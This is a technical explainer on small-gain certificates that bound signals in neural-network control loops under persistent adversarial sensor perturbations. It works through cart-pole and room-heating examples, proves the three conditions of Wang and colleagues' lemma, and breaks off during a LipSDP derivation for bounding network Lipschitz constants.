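# Small-gain certificates for neural network controllers under sensor attack

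## Feedback loops, signal gains and attacks on sensors

A small-gain certificate is a mathematical proof that the signals in a control system stay within known limits even while somebody tampers with the sensors. It comes from control theory, the mathematics of machines steered by feedback, and requires only one number for each part of the system, an upper limit on how strongly that part can amplify a signal. In *Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation*, Wang, Weng and Daniel (2019) applied such a test to a neural network controller. The conference version followed as *Neural Network Control Policy Verification With Persistent Adversarial Perturbation* (2020). They were concerned that a small change in a neural network's input can cause a large change in its output, which results in a wrong label in an image classifier but moves a physical object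 in a controller.

### A pole on a cart

The standard small example is a cart on a straight track with a pole hinged to its top. The pole falls over if left alone, so a controller pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole upright, the way a person balances a broom on an open palm.

The loop consists of a plant, sensors and a policy. The plant is the physical system under control, here the cart and the pole. Four numbers describe its state x: the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and turning speed. Sensors turn the state into a measurement y. The policy π is a trained neural network that maps the measurement to an action u = π(y), here a force on the cart. The force changes the state, the sensors measure the new state, and the cycle repeats. In the version Wang and colleagues used, one cycle takes 0.02 seconds.

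Close to the upright position a linear model describes the plant well. With a cart of mass 1 and a pole of mass 0.1, their equations give, for the lean θ (in radians) and the turning speed ω:

θ[t+1] = θ[t] + 0.02 ω[t]

ω[t+1] = ω[t] + 0.316 θ[t] − 0.0293 u[t]

The term 0.316 θ[t] represents gravity, which makes a pole that leans slightly turn faster in the direction it already leans. The controller can oppose gravity only through the last term.

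### The attack

The attacker adds a signal w to the measurements. If the policy receives all four state variables, it reads y[t] = x[t] + w[t] instead of the true state x[t]. In the cart-pole case, the attacker alters only the angle measurement, so the other three components of w are zero. No component of w may exceed a fixed bound w∞ in magnitude. Within that bound, the attacker may choose any value at each step, and the attack continues indefinitely. Wang and colleagues call such an attack persistent. Other attacks, such as blocking a sensor, need a different treatment.

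Control engineers have long modelled non-malicious sensor errors in the same way. In *Robust Control of Nonlinear Strict-feedback Systems with Measurement Errors* (2011), Liu, Jiang and Hill wrote each measurement as the true value plus an error and used a small-gain condition to limit the effect of the errors. Their paper does not consider neural networks or attackers.

An attacker who knows how the plant responds can time the sensor errors so that their effects add up, whereas the effects of random noise mostly cancel out. In *Toward Evaluating Robustness of Deep Reinforcement Learning with Continuous Control*, Weng, Dvijotham and colleagues (2020) attacked trained controllers on several simulated bodies, including a cart-pole. Their attacks, which first learned a model of the dynamics, degraded the controllers and drove them into unsafe states much more effectively than attacks without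 such a model. A certificate therefore has to hold for every error sequence within the limit w∞. These include the worst sequence and any that the attacker chooses in response to the cart's motion, so the certificate needs no assumption about the attacker's skill.

### Why a certificate for the network alone is not enough

Tools that certify neural networks existed before anyone applied them to control. Given a set of inputs, such a tool computes a set that contains every output the network can produce from them. This is enough for an image classifier, because the label does not affect the next image.

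In a control loop, the controller's output affects its later inputs. Suppose, for illustration, that the pole stands upright and at rest, that the attacker adds 0.01 radian (a little over half a degree) to the angle reading, and that the policy answers a measured lean with 50 newtons per radian. The policy then pushes with 0.5 newtons, although the pole is not leaning. One step later, the pole turns at about −0.015 radians per second and the cart rolls at about 0.01 metres per second. The sensors report this real motion correctly, so the second action responds both to the new false angle reading and to the motion that the first action caused. After a few hundred steps, every earlier false reading has affected the state.

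A certificate for the network alone has the form "if the measurement stays in this range, the action stays in that range". But the measurement depends on earlier actions, which depended on earlier measurements. The certificate's condition is therefore what we want to prove, and proving it without circular reasoning requires an argument about the whole loop.

Researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains policies by trial and reward, ran into the same difficulty. *CROP* (2021) separates the guarantee that an attack does not change the action at a given state from the guarantee that the total reward of a run stays above some value when the attacker perturbs every step. *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2021) explains why a popular method for the first problem, adding random Gaussian noise to the input, does not carry over to the second. The method's proof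 compares two Gaussian distributions of the same shape, one shifted by the attack. In a sequence of observations, however, the agent's first action can reveal the noisy first observation. The attacker can then choose the second shift based on the noise in the first observation, so the overall distribution is no longer a shifted Gaussian and the proof fails.

### Measuring signals

To reason about the whole loop, we need to measure the size of a signal over all time. The peak norm is the largest absolute value that any component of the signal takes at any time. The energy norm is the square root of the sum of the squares of all the signal's values.

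The two norms behave very differently under an attack that never stops. If an attack shifts every sensor reading by 0.01 radian, at fifty readings a second, its peak norm stays at 0.01. Its energy norm is about 0.55 after one minute and about 21 after one day, and it grows without limit. A theorem that bounds the energy of the pole's motion by some multiple of the attack's energy is then true but useless, because the bound is infinite. As Wang and colleagues point out, some earlier certificates for neural network controllers did assume an attack of finite energy, so they cover only attacks that die away. The peak norm also suits safety requirements, which usually limit a peak, as in "the pole never leans by more than so many degrees".

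The gain of a block, such as a constant, a linear system or a neural network, is the supremum, over all inputs, of the size of the output divided by the size of the input. Its value depends on the norm used to measure size. *Lecture 5 — Input–output stability*, from Lund University's engineering faculty (LTH), shows that in the energy norm, the gain of a stable linear system equals the highest point of its frequency response. Stanford's *The ℓ∞ induced norm* (2008) proves that in the peak norm, the gain is the sum |g(0)| + |g(1)| + |g(2)| + …, where g is the impulse response, the output that follows a single input of size 1. This sum is known as the peak gain or L1 norm.

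The output at time t is the sum of the terms g(t − k) u(k). Each term is at most |g(t − k)| times the peak of the input, so the output is at most the sum of the |g(t − k)| times that peak. The proof is completed by constructing an input that brings the output as close to this bound as desired. This input consists of the signs of the impulse response, reversed in time.

Suppose, for example, that the impulse response is 1, 1, −1 and zero afterwards, so that the peak gain is 3. A constant input of 1 produces an output that settles at 1, and a sinusoid of amplitude 1 produces an output amplitude of at most about 2.24. The input −1, 1, 1 produces an output of 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 at the third step. Knowledge of the system helps an attacker because finding that input requires knowing the impulse response. This advantage is limited, since according to Stanford the peak gain of a stable system with n poles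 (roughly, n internal states) is at most 2n + 1 times the gain for sinusoids.

We can now define a safe closed loop as one that is input-output stable, which for Wang and colleagues means that the gain from the attack w to the state, the measurement and the action is finite. Under a persistent attack the pole keeps swaying, but the sway is at most a fixed multiple of the attack. This definition is slightly stricter than the older rule that every bounded input should give a bounded output. A block that squares its input satisfies the older rule but has no finite gain, because the ratio of output to input grows with the input.

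### The small-gain theorem

Put two blocks S1 and S2 in a ring, so that the output of each feeds the other, and let outside signals r1 and r2 enter at the two junctions. The signals that arrive at the blocks are

e1 = r1 + S2(e2) and e2 = r2 + S1(e1).

Both blocks are stable, with gains γ1 and γ2. The small-gain theorem states that the closed loop is input-output stable if γ1γ2 < 1.

To derive it, write ‖·‖ for the size of a signal and apply the definition of gain twice:

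‖e1‖ ≤ ‖r1‖ + γ2‖e2‖ ≤ ‖r1‖ + γ2‖r2‖ + γ1γ2‖e1‖.

Call the first two terms on the right R and the product of the gains q, so that ‖e1‖ ≤ R + q‖e1‖. Now insert this inequality into its own right-hand side, again and again:

‖e1‖ ≤ R (1 + q + q² + … + qⁿ⁻¹) + qⁿ‖e1‖.

Each power of q corresponds to one more pass around the loop. If q is below 1, the last term tends to zero, the series in the brackets sums to 1/(1 − q), and ‖e1‖ ≤ R/(1 − q). The same steps bound e2.

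The argument has one gap, because the last term shrinks to zero only if ‖e1‖ is finite, which is what the argument was meant to prove. LTH closes the gap by measuring every signal only up to some time T. Each signal's size is finite up to T, so the argument works there. The resulting bound does not contain T, so it holds for all time. LTH gives the proof for the energy norm, but it also works for the peak norm because no step depends on the choice of norm.

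For a sensor attack, let S1 be the policy, with policy gain γπ, and let S2 be the plant, with peak gain g_yu from the action u to the measurement y. The attack enters where the measurement reaches the policy, and the theorem gives

‖y‖ ≤ w∞ / (1 − γπ g_yu).

If the product γπ g_yu is 0.5, the measurement never exceeds twice the attack. At 0.9 the bound rises to ten times the attack, and at 0.99 to a hundred times, so the guarantee has little practical value for a loop that barely passes the test.

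This formula does not yet apply to the pole on the cart, because the pole falls without a controller and its plant therefore has no finite gain. One must first treat a linear part of the policy as part of the plant. The model of the plant is also never exact, and the policy gain may hold only for small measurements. The same argument, adjusted for the model error and the limited range of measurements, leads to the three conditions of the certificate.

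The small-gain theorem goes back to George Zames. According to *The Legacy of George Zames* (1998), he laid the groundwork in his doctoral thesis at MIT, where he defined the gain of a system and studied feedback with the contraction mapping principle, a tool from pure mathematics. The theorem is the first in his paper *On the input-output stability of time-varying nonlinear feedback systems Part one* (1966), and it shows that the closed loop is bounded if the open-loop gain is less than one. Engineers already had Nyquist's criterion, an exact test of a loop's stability based on its frequency response, but it works only for linear systems that do not change over time. Zames's theorem also covers nonlinear and time-varying systems. Marquez and Chen credit the input-output approach to Popov, Zames and Sandberg. *A Condition for the L8-Stability of Feedback Systems* (1964), a brief in the Bell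 System Technical Journal, had already given a condition under which bounded inputs produce bounded outputs in a loop with one nonlinear element.

Zames remarked at the end of his paper that coarse information about a system might be enough to judge its behaviour, without the details of its internal structure. This approach suits a trained neural network well, because a reader can inspect all of its weights and still learn almost nothing about how it will behave in a feedback loop.

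### What a failed test means

The small-gain theorem gives a sufficient condition for stability, so a loop that fails it may still be stable. LTH illustrates how conservative the condition can be with a linear plant whose transfer function is 2/(s + 1)² and whose gain in the energy norm is 2. The controller multiplies the measurement by a constant K and feeds it back with a minus sign. The theorem proves stability for K below 1/2, whereas Nyquist's criterion proves it for every K ≥ 0.

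The gap arises because a gain measures how large a signal can get but not its sign or timing. The feedback in this loop opposes the disturbance, but the small-gain theorem has to allow for feedback that reinforces the disturbance on every trip around the loop. Tests that use more information do better. For example, the circle criterion also uses the fact that the controller's output always has the same sign as its input. It proves stability for K below 4, even if the controller is nonlinear.

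*The Necessity of the Small-Gain Theorem for Time-Varying and Nonlinear Systems* proves that, for signals of finite energy, a modified small-gain condition is both necessary and sufficient for a loop to stay stable against an entire class of perturbations. If the second block could be any system up to a certain gain, a more sophisticated test can improve little on this condition. But a trained policy is one particular function, and a loop containing it can fail the small-gain test by a wide margin and still balance the pole under every permitted attack. Showing that such a loop is unsafe requires finding a permitted attack that makes the pole fall.

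## The three conditions and why they suffice

Wang and colleagues add a block to represent error in the plant model, and they track the measurements for which the policy gain holds, since its range is limited. The single inequality γπ g_yu < 1 then becomes the three inequalities of their Lemma 1. They take the lemma from robust control theory and use it as the baseline for their own stronger test.

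### The plant with its model error

The plant model is linear and runs in discrete time:

x[t+1] = A x[t] + B u[t] + B_w w[t] + B_δ δ[t]

y[t] = C x[t] + D_w w[t]

α[t] = C_α x[t] + D_αu u[t] + D_αw w[t]

The capital letters are fixed matrices. D_w determines which measurements the attacker can falsify, and B_w is zero if the attacker can reach only the sensors. The policy closes one loop, u[t] = π(y[t]). The uncertainty block closes another, δ = Δ(α). Here α collects the signals the model error depends on, and δ is the correction the error adds to the next state.

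A plant with a single state variable is enough to show how everything works:

x[t+1] = 0.5 x[t] + 0.2 u[t] + δ[t], y[t] = x[t] + w[t], α[t] = x[t], γΔ = 0.1.

As an illustration, x could be the number of degrees by which a room is too warm, and u the heater setting relative to its normal level. Half of any excess warmth disappears by the next step, one unit of heating adds 0.2 degrees, and the attacker falsifies the thermometer reading. The value γΔ = 0.1 means the model error adds or removes at most a tenth of the largest deviation so far. This covers, for example, a room that keeps between 40 and 60 per cent of its excess warmth when the model assumes 50.

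### Computing the peak gains

Each peak gain is the sum of the absolute values of an impulse response, and the plant's matrices give that response directly. From u to y it is 0, CB, CAB, CA²B and so on. The leading zero is there because an action takes one step to reach the measurement. From w to y the response is D_w, CB_w, CAB_w and so on. The lemma uses six of these gains, which for the room are:

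| Gain | From | To | Impulse response | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g_yu | action | measurement | 0, 0.2, 0.1, 0.05, … | 0.4 |
| g_yw | attack | measurement | 1, 0, 0, 0, … | 1 |
| g_yδ | model error | measurement | 0, 1, 0.5, 0.25, … | 2 |
| g_αu | action | input of Δ | 0, 0.2, 0.1, 0.05, … | 0.4 |
| g_αw | attack | input of Δ | 0, 0, 0, 0, … | 0 |
| g_αδ | model error | input of Δ | 0, 1, 0.5, 0.25, … | 2 |

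With several inputs and outputs, each term of the response is a matrix. We add the absolute values of each entry over time, then sum each row and take the largest row sum. We sum across a row because all the inputs can take their worst values together.

A computer cannot add infinitely many terms, but it can compute a safe upper bound on the gain from finitely many. For the response from an input to the state, let g be the full gain and S the gain of the first N terms. Choose N large enough that r, the largest row sum of |A^N|, is less than 1. The remaining terms are the whole response multiplied by A^N, so they contribute at most r g, and g ≤ S + r g. Because the plant is stable, g is finite, so subtracting r g from both sides gives g ≤ S/(1 − r). For the action in the room example, four terms give S = 0.375 and r = 0.0625, so the bound is 0.375/0.9375 = 0.4, which is the exact gain.

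### The conditions

Lemma 1 has three conditions:

(1) β1 = γΔ g_αδ < 1

(2) β2 = γπ [g_yu + γΔ g_yδ g_αu / (1 − β1)] < 1

(3) [g_yw + γΔ g_yδ g_αw / (1 − β1)] w∞ / (1 − β2) ≤ y∞

If all three hold, the closed loop is input-output stable over the region ‖y‖ ≤ y∞ for every attack within w∞.

Condition (1) concerns the plant and the model error Δ with the policy switched off. A disturbance that leaves Δ passes through the plant and returns to Δ multiplied by at most β1. If β1 could reach 1, the disturbance might persist or grow even without the policy or an attacker.

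Condition (2) does the same for a disturbance that passes through the policy. An action affects the next measurements directly, with gain g_yu, and indirectly, from u to α, through Δ, and from δ to y. On the indirect path, the signal may loop between Δ and the plant any number of times before it reaches y, and the factor 1/(1 − β1) = 1 + β1 + β1² + … accounts for all of these loops. Condition (2) therefore rules out a disturbance that returns to the policy at full size after passing through the plant and the model error.

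The attack bound w∞ appears only in condition (3). The left side is the largest measurement that the attack can produce, and it must lie within the range where somebody has established the policy gain. Without condition (3), an attack could push the measurement past y∞, where the network may react far more strongly than γπ suggests. It can help to multiply the condition out. Write M for the bracket in (3), the gain from the attack to the measurement before the policy reacts. Then (3) is the same as

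β2 y∞ + M w∞ ≤ y∞.

The range up to y∞ must have room for what comes back round the loop and for the fresh attack.

For the room, β1 = 0.1 × 2 = 0.2 and β2 = γπ (0.4 + 0.1 × 2 × 0.4 / 0.8) = 0.5 γπ. Four fifths of β2 comes from the direct path and one fifth from the path through the model error. Suppose the policy has gain 0.8 for measurements up to y∞ = 1. Then β2 = 0.4, and since M = 1, condition (3) becomes 0.4 + w∞ ≤ 1, so the certificate covers attacks up to 0.6.

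The lemma bounds the measurement, but a safety requirement usually concerns the true state. Subtracting the attack from the measurement gives only |x| ≤ 1 + 0.6 = 1.6. Adding up what the action and the model error contribute through the plant gives a much tighter bound. The action is at most 0.8, so it contributes at most 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 to the state. The model error contributes at most 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 times the largest value of the state. So ‖x‖ ≤ 0.32 + 0.2‖x‖, and the room never deviates from its target by more than 0.4 degrees. An engineer would still compare this 0.4 with the room's allowed deviation, because a stable loop can exceed it.

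### Deriving the conditions

The derivation first bounds δ, then uses that bound for y. From the gain of Δ and the third plant equation,

‖δ‖ ≤ γΔ‖α‖ ≤ γΔ (g_αu‖u‖ + g_αw‖w‖) + β1‖δ‖.

Move the last term to the left and divide by 1 − β1, which is positive by condition (1):

‖δ‖ ≤ γΔ (g_αu‖u‖ + g_αw‖w‖) / (1 − β1).

The measurement satisfies ‖y‖ ≤ g_yu‖u‖ + g_yw‖w‖ + g_yδ‖δ‖. Insert the bound on δ, collect the terms in ‖u‖ and ‖w‖, and replace ‖u‖ by γπ‖y‖. What remains is

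‖y‖ ≤ β2‖y‖ + M‖w‖.

Condition (2) allows the same rearrangement, which gives ‖y‖ ≤ M w∞ / (1 − β2). This upper bound is the left side of condition (3), so it is at most y∞.

Wang and colleagues prove the lemma in this way, but the proof as written has two gaps. First, it subtracts β1‖δ‖ and β2‖y‖ from both sides of an inequality without showing that these norms are finite. The basic small-gain argument has the same gap. Second, the step from ‖u‖ to γπ‖y‖ is valid only while the measurement stays within y∞, yet the proof uses this step to conclude that the measurement stays within y∞.

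### Closing the gap by induction over time

Arguing one time step at a time closes both gaps. Let ‖s‖_T be the largest absolute value of a signal s through step T, which is always finite. Let Y = M w∞ / (1 − β2), the left side of condition (3). Condition (3) gives Y ≤ y∞, and rearranging the definition of Y gives Y = β2 Y + M w∞. We claim that |y[t]| ≤ Y at every step t.

At step 0 the state is zero, so y[0] = D_w w[0]. Because D_w is the first term of the response from w to y, |y[0]| is at most g_yw w∞, which is no larger than Y.

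Now suppose that the claim holds up to step T − 1. All the measurements so far lie within y∞, so the policy gain applies to each of them and ‖u‖_{T−1} ≤ γπ Y. The uncertainty block is causal, meaning that its output depends only on present and past inputs, so its gain also holds for signals cut off at step T − 1. The bound on δ then goes through as before, with one difference: ‖δ‖_{T−1} is known to be finite, and subtracting β1‖δ‖_{T−1} is legitimate. This gives

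‖δ‖_{T−1} ≤ γΔ (g_αu γπ Y + g_αw w∞) / (1 − β1).

Actions and model errors take one step to reach the measurement, so y[T] depends on u and δ only up to step T − 1, but on the attack up to step T. Combining the bounds gives |y[T]| ≤ β2 Y + M w∞ = Y, so the claim holds at step T and, by induction, at every step. Bounds on u, δ, α and x follow from the bound on y.

The gaps are therefore in the written proof and do not affect the result. Wang and colleagues use an induction of this kind to prove the stronger test in the same paper, and they also show that any loop that meets the conditions of Lemma 1 passes that test. Together, these two results give a sound proof that the signals stay bounded.

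### What the proof assumes

The induction makes it easy to see where each assumption enters.

The plant must be stable without the controller, because otherwise the impulse responses do not die away and the peak gains are infinite. The pole on the cart does not satisfy this assumption.

No signal travels around a loop within a single step. In the plant equations, y[t] contains neither u[t] nor δ[t], and α[t] does not contain δ[t]. One can therefore compute y, u, α, δ and then the next state in that order, with each depending only on values already known. Small gains alone do not guarantee this. Suppose that the action affected the measurement within the same step, with y = w + u, and that the policy output −0.5 when y is at least 1 and 0 otherwise. This policy has a gain of only 0.5, but the equations have no solution for w = 1.2. If the policy outputs −0.5, then y = 0.7, for which the policy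 outputs 0. If it outputs 0, then y = 1.2, for which it outputs −0.5.

The bound |π(y)| ≤ γπ|y| implies that the policy outputs zero when the measurement is zero. A trained network with bias terms will usually output some small value b instead, and then no finite γπ satisfies the bound. The simplest fix is to use |π(y)| ≤ |b| + γπ|y|. The proof is then the same except for an extra term (β2/γπ)|b| beside M w∞. In the room example, an offset of 0.1 would use up 0.05 of the 0.6 available to the attacker.

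Wang and colleagues assume that the initial state is zero to simplify the presentation, and note that the method extends to other initial states. A nonzero initial state adds a term that fades over time, and its peak takes up part of the range. If the room starts 0.1 degrees too warm, the bound on the measurement increases by 0.1 directly and by 0.025 through the model error, and the certified attack falls from 0.6 to 0.475. This reduction is larger than necessary because the calculation adds the peak effects of the initial warmth and the attack as if they occurred at the same moment.

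The policy gain holds for all measurements up to y∞, and Δ is causal with a gain of at most γΔ. Obtaining these numbers for a real network and plant is a separate problem, and the certificate is only as reliable as they are. The policy must also be static, meaning that the action depends only on the current measurement. A policy that uses the last few measurements meets this condition if the plant's state and measurement vectors include the stored values.

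The conditions do not include differentiability. Wang and colleagues state the lemma for locally Lipschitz continuous policies, which excludes jumps, but the induction uses no property of the network other than its gain.

### The conditions as one matrix

Conditions (1) and (2) look lopsided because the derivation deals with δ before y. They can be combined into a single statement in which the policy and the model error play the same role. Suppose that ȳ and ᾱ are bounds on the peaks of y and α. After one pass through the policy, the uncertainty block and the plant, the new bounds are

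γπ g_yu ȳ + γΔ g_yδ ᾱ + g_yw w∞ for y, and

γπ g_αu ȳ + γΔ g_αδ ᾱ + g_αw w∞ for α.

The four coefficients of ȳ and ᾱ form a 2-by-2 matrix G of loop gains. A disturbance dies out over repeated passes exactly when the spectral radius of G, the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues, is below 1.

For the room with γπ = 0.8, both rows of G are (0.32, 0.2), and the eigenvalues are 0.52 and 0. With an attack of 0.6 and bounds that start at zero, successive passes give (0.6, 0), (0.792, 0.192), (0.892, 0.292) and so on. Each pass multiplies the remaining distance to (1, 0.4), the bounds on measurement and state found earlier, by 0.52.

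Conditions (1) and (2) together are equivalent to a spectral radius below 1. The proof rests on the identity

det(I − G) = (1 − γπ g_yu)(1 − β1) − γπ γΔ g_yδ g_αu = (1 − β1)(1 − β2).

If both conditions hold, det(I − G) is positive, and so is the product (1 − γπ g_yu)(1 − β1). Since β1 < 1, both diagonal entries of G are then below 1. The eigenvalues λ1 and λ2 of G are real because G is a 2-by-2 matrix with no negative entries. Since det(I − G) = (1 − λ1)(1 − λ2) is positive, the eigenvalues are either both below 1 or both above 1. Their sum equals the sum of the diagonal entries, which is below 2, so both are below 1. Conversely, the spectral radius of such a matrix is at least as large as each diagonal entry. A spectral radius below 1 therefore gives β1 < 1, and the positive determinant then gives β2 < 1.

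The spectral radius does not depend on units, which is a practical advantage. A cruder approach would treat the policy and the model error as one block and apply the small-gain theorem once. In the room example, that block has gain 0.8, the larger of the policy's 0.8 and the model error's 0.1, and the plant has gain 0.4 + 2 = 2.4. The product is 1.92, so the test fails, because it assigns the model error the policy's gain, which is eight times too high.

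The matrix form comes from robust control research in the early 1990s. In a 1991 journal article, reprinted in Pearson's *Robust Control System Design* (1995), Mustafa Khammash and Pearson solved this problem for any number of uncertain blocks around a stable linear system. For two blocks, their table gives conditions (1) and (2), with the gains γπ and γΔ absorbed into the system. In a companion paper, *Robustness Synthesis for Discrete-time Systems with Structured Uncertainty* (1991), Khammash and Pearson express the conditions using the spectral radius of a nonnegative matrix and use them to design controllers. Engineers can treat several sources of model error separately just by using a larger matrix.

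Their result is stronger than Lemma 1 in one respect, because they proved that the conditions are necessary as well as sufficient. If each block has one input and one output, a loop that fails (1) or (2) is unstable for at least one choice of blocks within the given gains. The conditions stay the same if nonlinear blocks are allowed in addition to linear time-varying ones. The proof in the article that Pearson reprinted relies on blocks with memory. When the input to such a block reaches a new peak, the block can output a value of that size with whichever sign is most destabilizing. A trained static policy cannot do this, so the proof of necessity does not apply to it.

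With several signals per block, Lemma 1 is somewhat conservative even by this standard. Suppose one sensor responds only to the action and another only to the model error. The lemma takes the largest row sum of each gain separately, so it combines the action's effect on the first sensor with the model error's effect on the second, as if both affected the same sensor. Khammash and Pearson's version for several channels avoids this by checking one row at a time.

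Condition (3) fits the same framework. The two engineers showed that limiting the effect of an outside signal is equivalent to keeping a slightly larger loop stable, in which a fictitious block feeds the output back to where that signal enters. Here the block turns the measurement into an attack, with gain w∞/y∞. Stability of the larger loop requires β2 + M w∞/y∞ < 1, which is condition (3) apart from the case of equality.

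### Policies with a global gain, and the energy norm

If γπ holds for measurements of every size, y∞ can be arbitrarily large and condition (3) is always satisfied. Conditions (1) and (2) then guarantee stability against attacks of any size, and the bound on the measurement grows in proportion to the attack. This is the classical form of the result, for which Wang and colleagues cite the 1991 article. But a gain valid everywhere can be much larger than one valid near the target. Suppose the policy in the room has gain 0.8 up to a measurement of 1, but 2.5 over all measurements. The global gain gives β2 = 1.25 and so cannot prove stability, but the local gain still certifies attacks up to 0.6.

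The derivation uses nothing specific to the peak norm, so it also works for the energy norm. Wang and colleagues state the energy-norm version for a global policy gain. Conditions (1) and (2) keep their form, with every gain, including γπ and γΔ, measured in the energy norm. For one input and one output, the energy gain never exceeds the peak gain, so a loop of single-channel blocks that passes the peak-norm version also passes this one if γπ and γΔ are the same. The two gains are equal in the room example because none of its impulse responses changes sign.

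Kovács and Hangos (1998), in *Notes on µ and ℓ1 Robustness Tests*, related the two versions to the structured singular value, the standard measure of how sensitive a linear loop is to errors in several separate blocks. They showed that when each block has one input and one output, the spectral radius of the matrix of energy gains is an upper bound on the structured singular value at all frequencies. The energy version of conditions (1) and (2) is therefore more conservative than a test based on the structured singular value, and the peak version is more conservative still.

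The energy version does not limit how far the state can go under a persistent attack, because such an attack has infinite energy. Over the first T steps, it does limit the measurement's root-mean-square value. Let c be the certified energy gain from the attack to the measurement, and suppose there is a single measurement. If the attack never exceeds w∞ in magnitude, its energy norm over those steps is at most w∞√T, so the root-mean-square value of the measurement is at most c w∞. But the same inequality would allow a single spike of height c w∞√T, which after one hour at fifty readings a second is about 424 times the root-mean-square bound.

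### Why the same bound covers opposite policies

In the room example, two opposite linear policies have a gain of 0.8. With u = +0.8y, the heater wrongly turns up when the thermometer reads too warm, while with u = −0.8y it turns down. The certificate gives both policies the same bounds, keeping the state within 0.4 and the measurement within 1.

For the miswired thermostat these bounds are exact. Let the attacker hold w at 0.6 and let the model error be δ = 0.1x, so that the room keeps 60 per cent of its warmth. Then

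x[t+1] = 0.5x + 0.16(x + 0.6) + 0.1x = 0.76x + 0.096.

The state rises to 0.374 after ten steps and approaches 0.096/0.24 = 0.4, while the measurement approaches 1. No smaller bound could hold for every policy and model error with these gains.

With the thermostat wired correctly, the action removes warmth:

x[t+1] = 0.5x − 0.16(x + w) + δ = 0.34x − 0.16w + δ.

The worst case is again δ = 0.1x, now with w held at −0.6, and the state approaches 0.096/0.56, or about 0.17, which is less than half the certified bound. The measurement stays below 0.78, so this policy could tolerate attacks up to about 0.78 before the measurement exceeded 1, compared with the certified 0.6.

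A gain ignores sign, so the proof bounds 0.5x − 0.16x by adding the sizes of the two terms. This bound is looser for stronger policies. Condition (2) requires γπ < 2, which is the exact limit for u = +Ky. For u = −Ky, however, the loop is stable for 0 ≤ K < 7 under any model error of gain 0.1. At K = 7, the error δ = −0.1x can turn each state x into −x at the next step, so the room alternates between too warm and too cold forever.

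## How the gain of a neural network is bounded

The certificate requires the policy gain γπ, which can't be read directly from the weights of a trained network. Even the closely related Lipschitz constant is NP-hard to compute, so exact methods can take time exponential in the size of the network. Practical tools instead compute an upper bound, and they differ in how tight the bound is and how large a network they can handle.

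### Gain and Lipschitz constant

Let ‖·‖ be the largest absolute value of any component. Over measurements up to y∞, the two quantities are

gain: the supremum of ‖π(y)‖ / ‖y‖ over all y ≠ 0 in the range,

Lipschitz constant: the supremum of ‖π(y) − π(y′)‖ / ‖y − y′‖ over all pairs y ≠ y′ in the range.

The gain relates the size of the action to the size of the measurement, whereas the Lipschitz constant relates changes in the action to changes in the measurement. Because the policy is static, a bound that holds at each step also holds for whole signals. Wang and colleagues also call γπ the local Lipschitz constant, but they define it as a gain, which is all the three conditions need.

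If π(0) = 0, setting y′ = 0 in the second definition gives the first, so the Lipschitz constant L is an upper bound on the gain, but it can be much larger than the gain. An example is the policy u = 10 relu(y − 0.9), where relu(v) is v for positive v and 0 otherwise. For measurements up to 1, the action never exceeds 1 and the gain is 1, but the Lipschitz constant is 10, the slope between 0.9 and 1. In the room example, where β2 = 0.5 γπ, using the gain gives β2 = 0.5, which satisfies condition (2), while using the Lipschitz constant gives β2 = 5, which does not.

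The network's action at y is the sum of the small changes along the straight line from 0 to y, so the gain depends on the average slope along that line. The Lipschitz constant depends on the steepest slope anywhere in the range, so it can be larger than the gain. Most tools bound the steepest slope because it follows from the Jacobian, the matrix of the network's partial derivatives.

### Networks that act on a zero measurement

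A trained network with biases (the constants that each layer adds) usually has no finite gain, because its output is not zero when the measurement y is zero. The policy u = 0.8y + 0.1 has a Lipschitz constant of 0.8, but at y = 0.001 the action u is about 101 times the measurement, and this ratio grows without limit as y approaches zero.

The earlier remedy of adding a constant to the bound also works with the Lipschitz constant, giving ‖π(y)‖ ≤ ‖π(0)‖ + L‖y‖. A designer who is free to change the policy can subtract π(0) from its output, which does not change the Lipschitz constant. Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026) do this in *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*.

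Another remedy is to compare two runs of the same loop. *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems* (Wang, Seiler and colleagues, 2026) does this for signals measured in the energy norm. The biases are the same in both runs, so they cancel in the first layer's difference: (Wy + b) − (Wy′ + b) = W(y − y′). In later layers, too, only the difference between the two runs matters. The small-gain argument then applies to the differences, with L in place of γπ and a bound on how much the model error's output changes relative to a change in its input.

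If one run is under attack and the other is not, the result limits how far the attack moves the state. It does not limit where the state would have gone without the attack. Wang, Seiler and colleagues illustrate this with a plant whose state follows

x[k+1] = (0.5 + βk) x[k] + b,

where the network always outputs b and the model error βk alternates between 0.2 and 0.1. Any two runs converge to each other, so the loop passes their test. For b = 1, however, every run ends up alternating between about 2.76 and 2.93 and never settles. A safety limit on the state therefore needs a separate bound on the run without an attack.

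### Multiplying layer norms

The oldest upper bound on L is the product of the norms of the network's weight matrices. Each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix, adds the biases and applies an activation function such as relu or tanh to each component. The matrix can enlarge the difference between two inputs by at most a factor of its norm, and relu and tanh never enlarge it.

A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons shows how this works:

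u = relu(y1 + y2) + relu(y1 − y2).

In the peak norm, the norm of a matrix is its largest row sum of absolute values. The first matrix has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), so its norm is 2. The output matrix, (1, 1), also has norm 2, so the product of the two norms is 4.

The true constant is 2. If both neurons are active, u = 2y1. If only one is, u is y1 + y2 or y1 − y2. In each case the absolute slopes add up to at most 2, and the measurement (1, 0) produces an action of 2, so the gain is 2 as well. The product is twice as large because it combines the largest changes in the two neurons' inputs, which cannot occur together. The first neuron's input changes most when y1 and y2 move in the same direction, and the second neuron's when they move in opposite directions.

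Each additional layer can add another such mismatch. The method works for networks of any size, but in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues regard its bounds as trivial.

### The LipSDP semidefinite program

Fazlyab and colleagues proposed LipSDP, a method that treats all the layers together. It measures changes by their Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of squares, and assumes only that the slope of each activation function always lies between 0 and 1. If a neuron's input changes by a and its output by c, then c lies between 0 and a, so c(a − c) ≥ 0.

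The network u = relu(y) + relu(−y), which computes the absolute value of y, is small enough to do by hand. Let the measurement change by d and the outputs of the two neurons by p and q. The action changes by p + q, and the slope fact gives p(d − p) ≥ 0 and q(−d − q) ≥ 0. We want to show that (p + q)² ≤ ρd² for some number ρ, because √ρ is then an upper bound on L. It suffices to find multipliers λ1, λ2 ≥ 0 such that

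(p + q)² − ρd² + 2λ1 p(d − p) + 2λ2 q(−d − q) ≤ 0 for all d, p and q.

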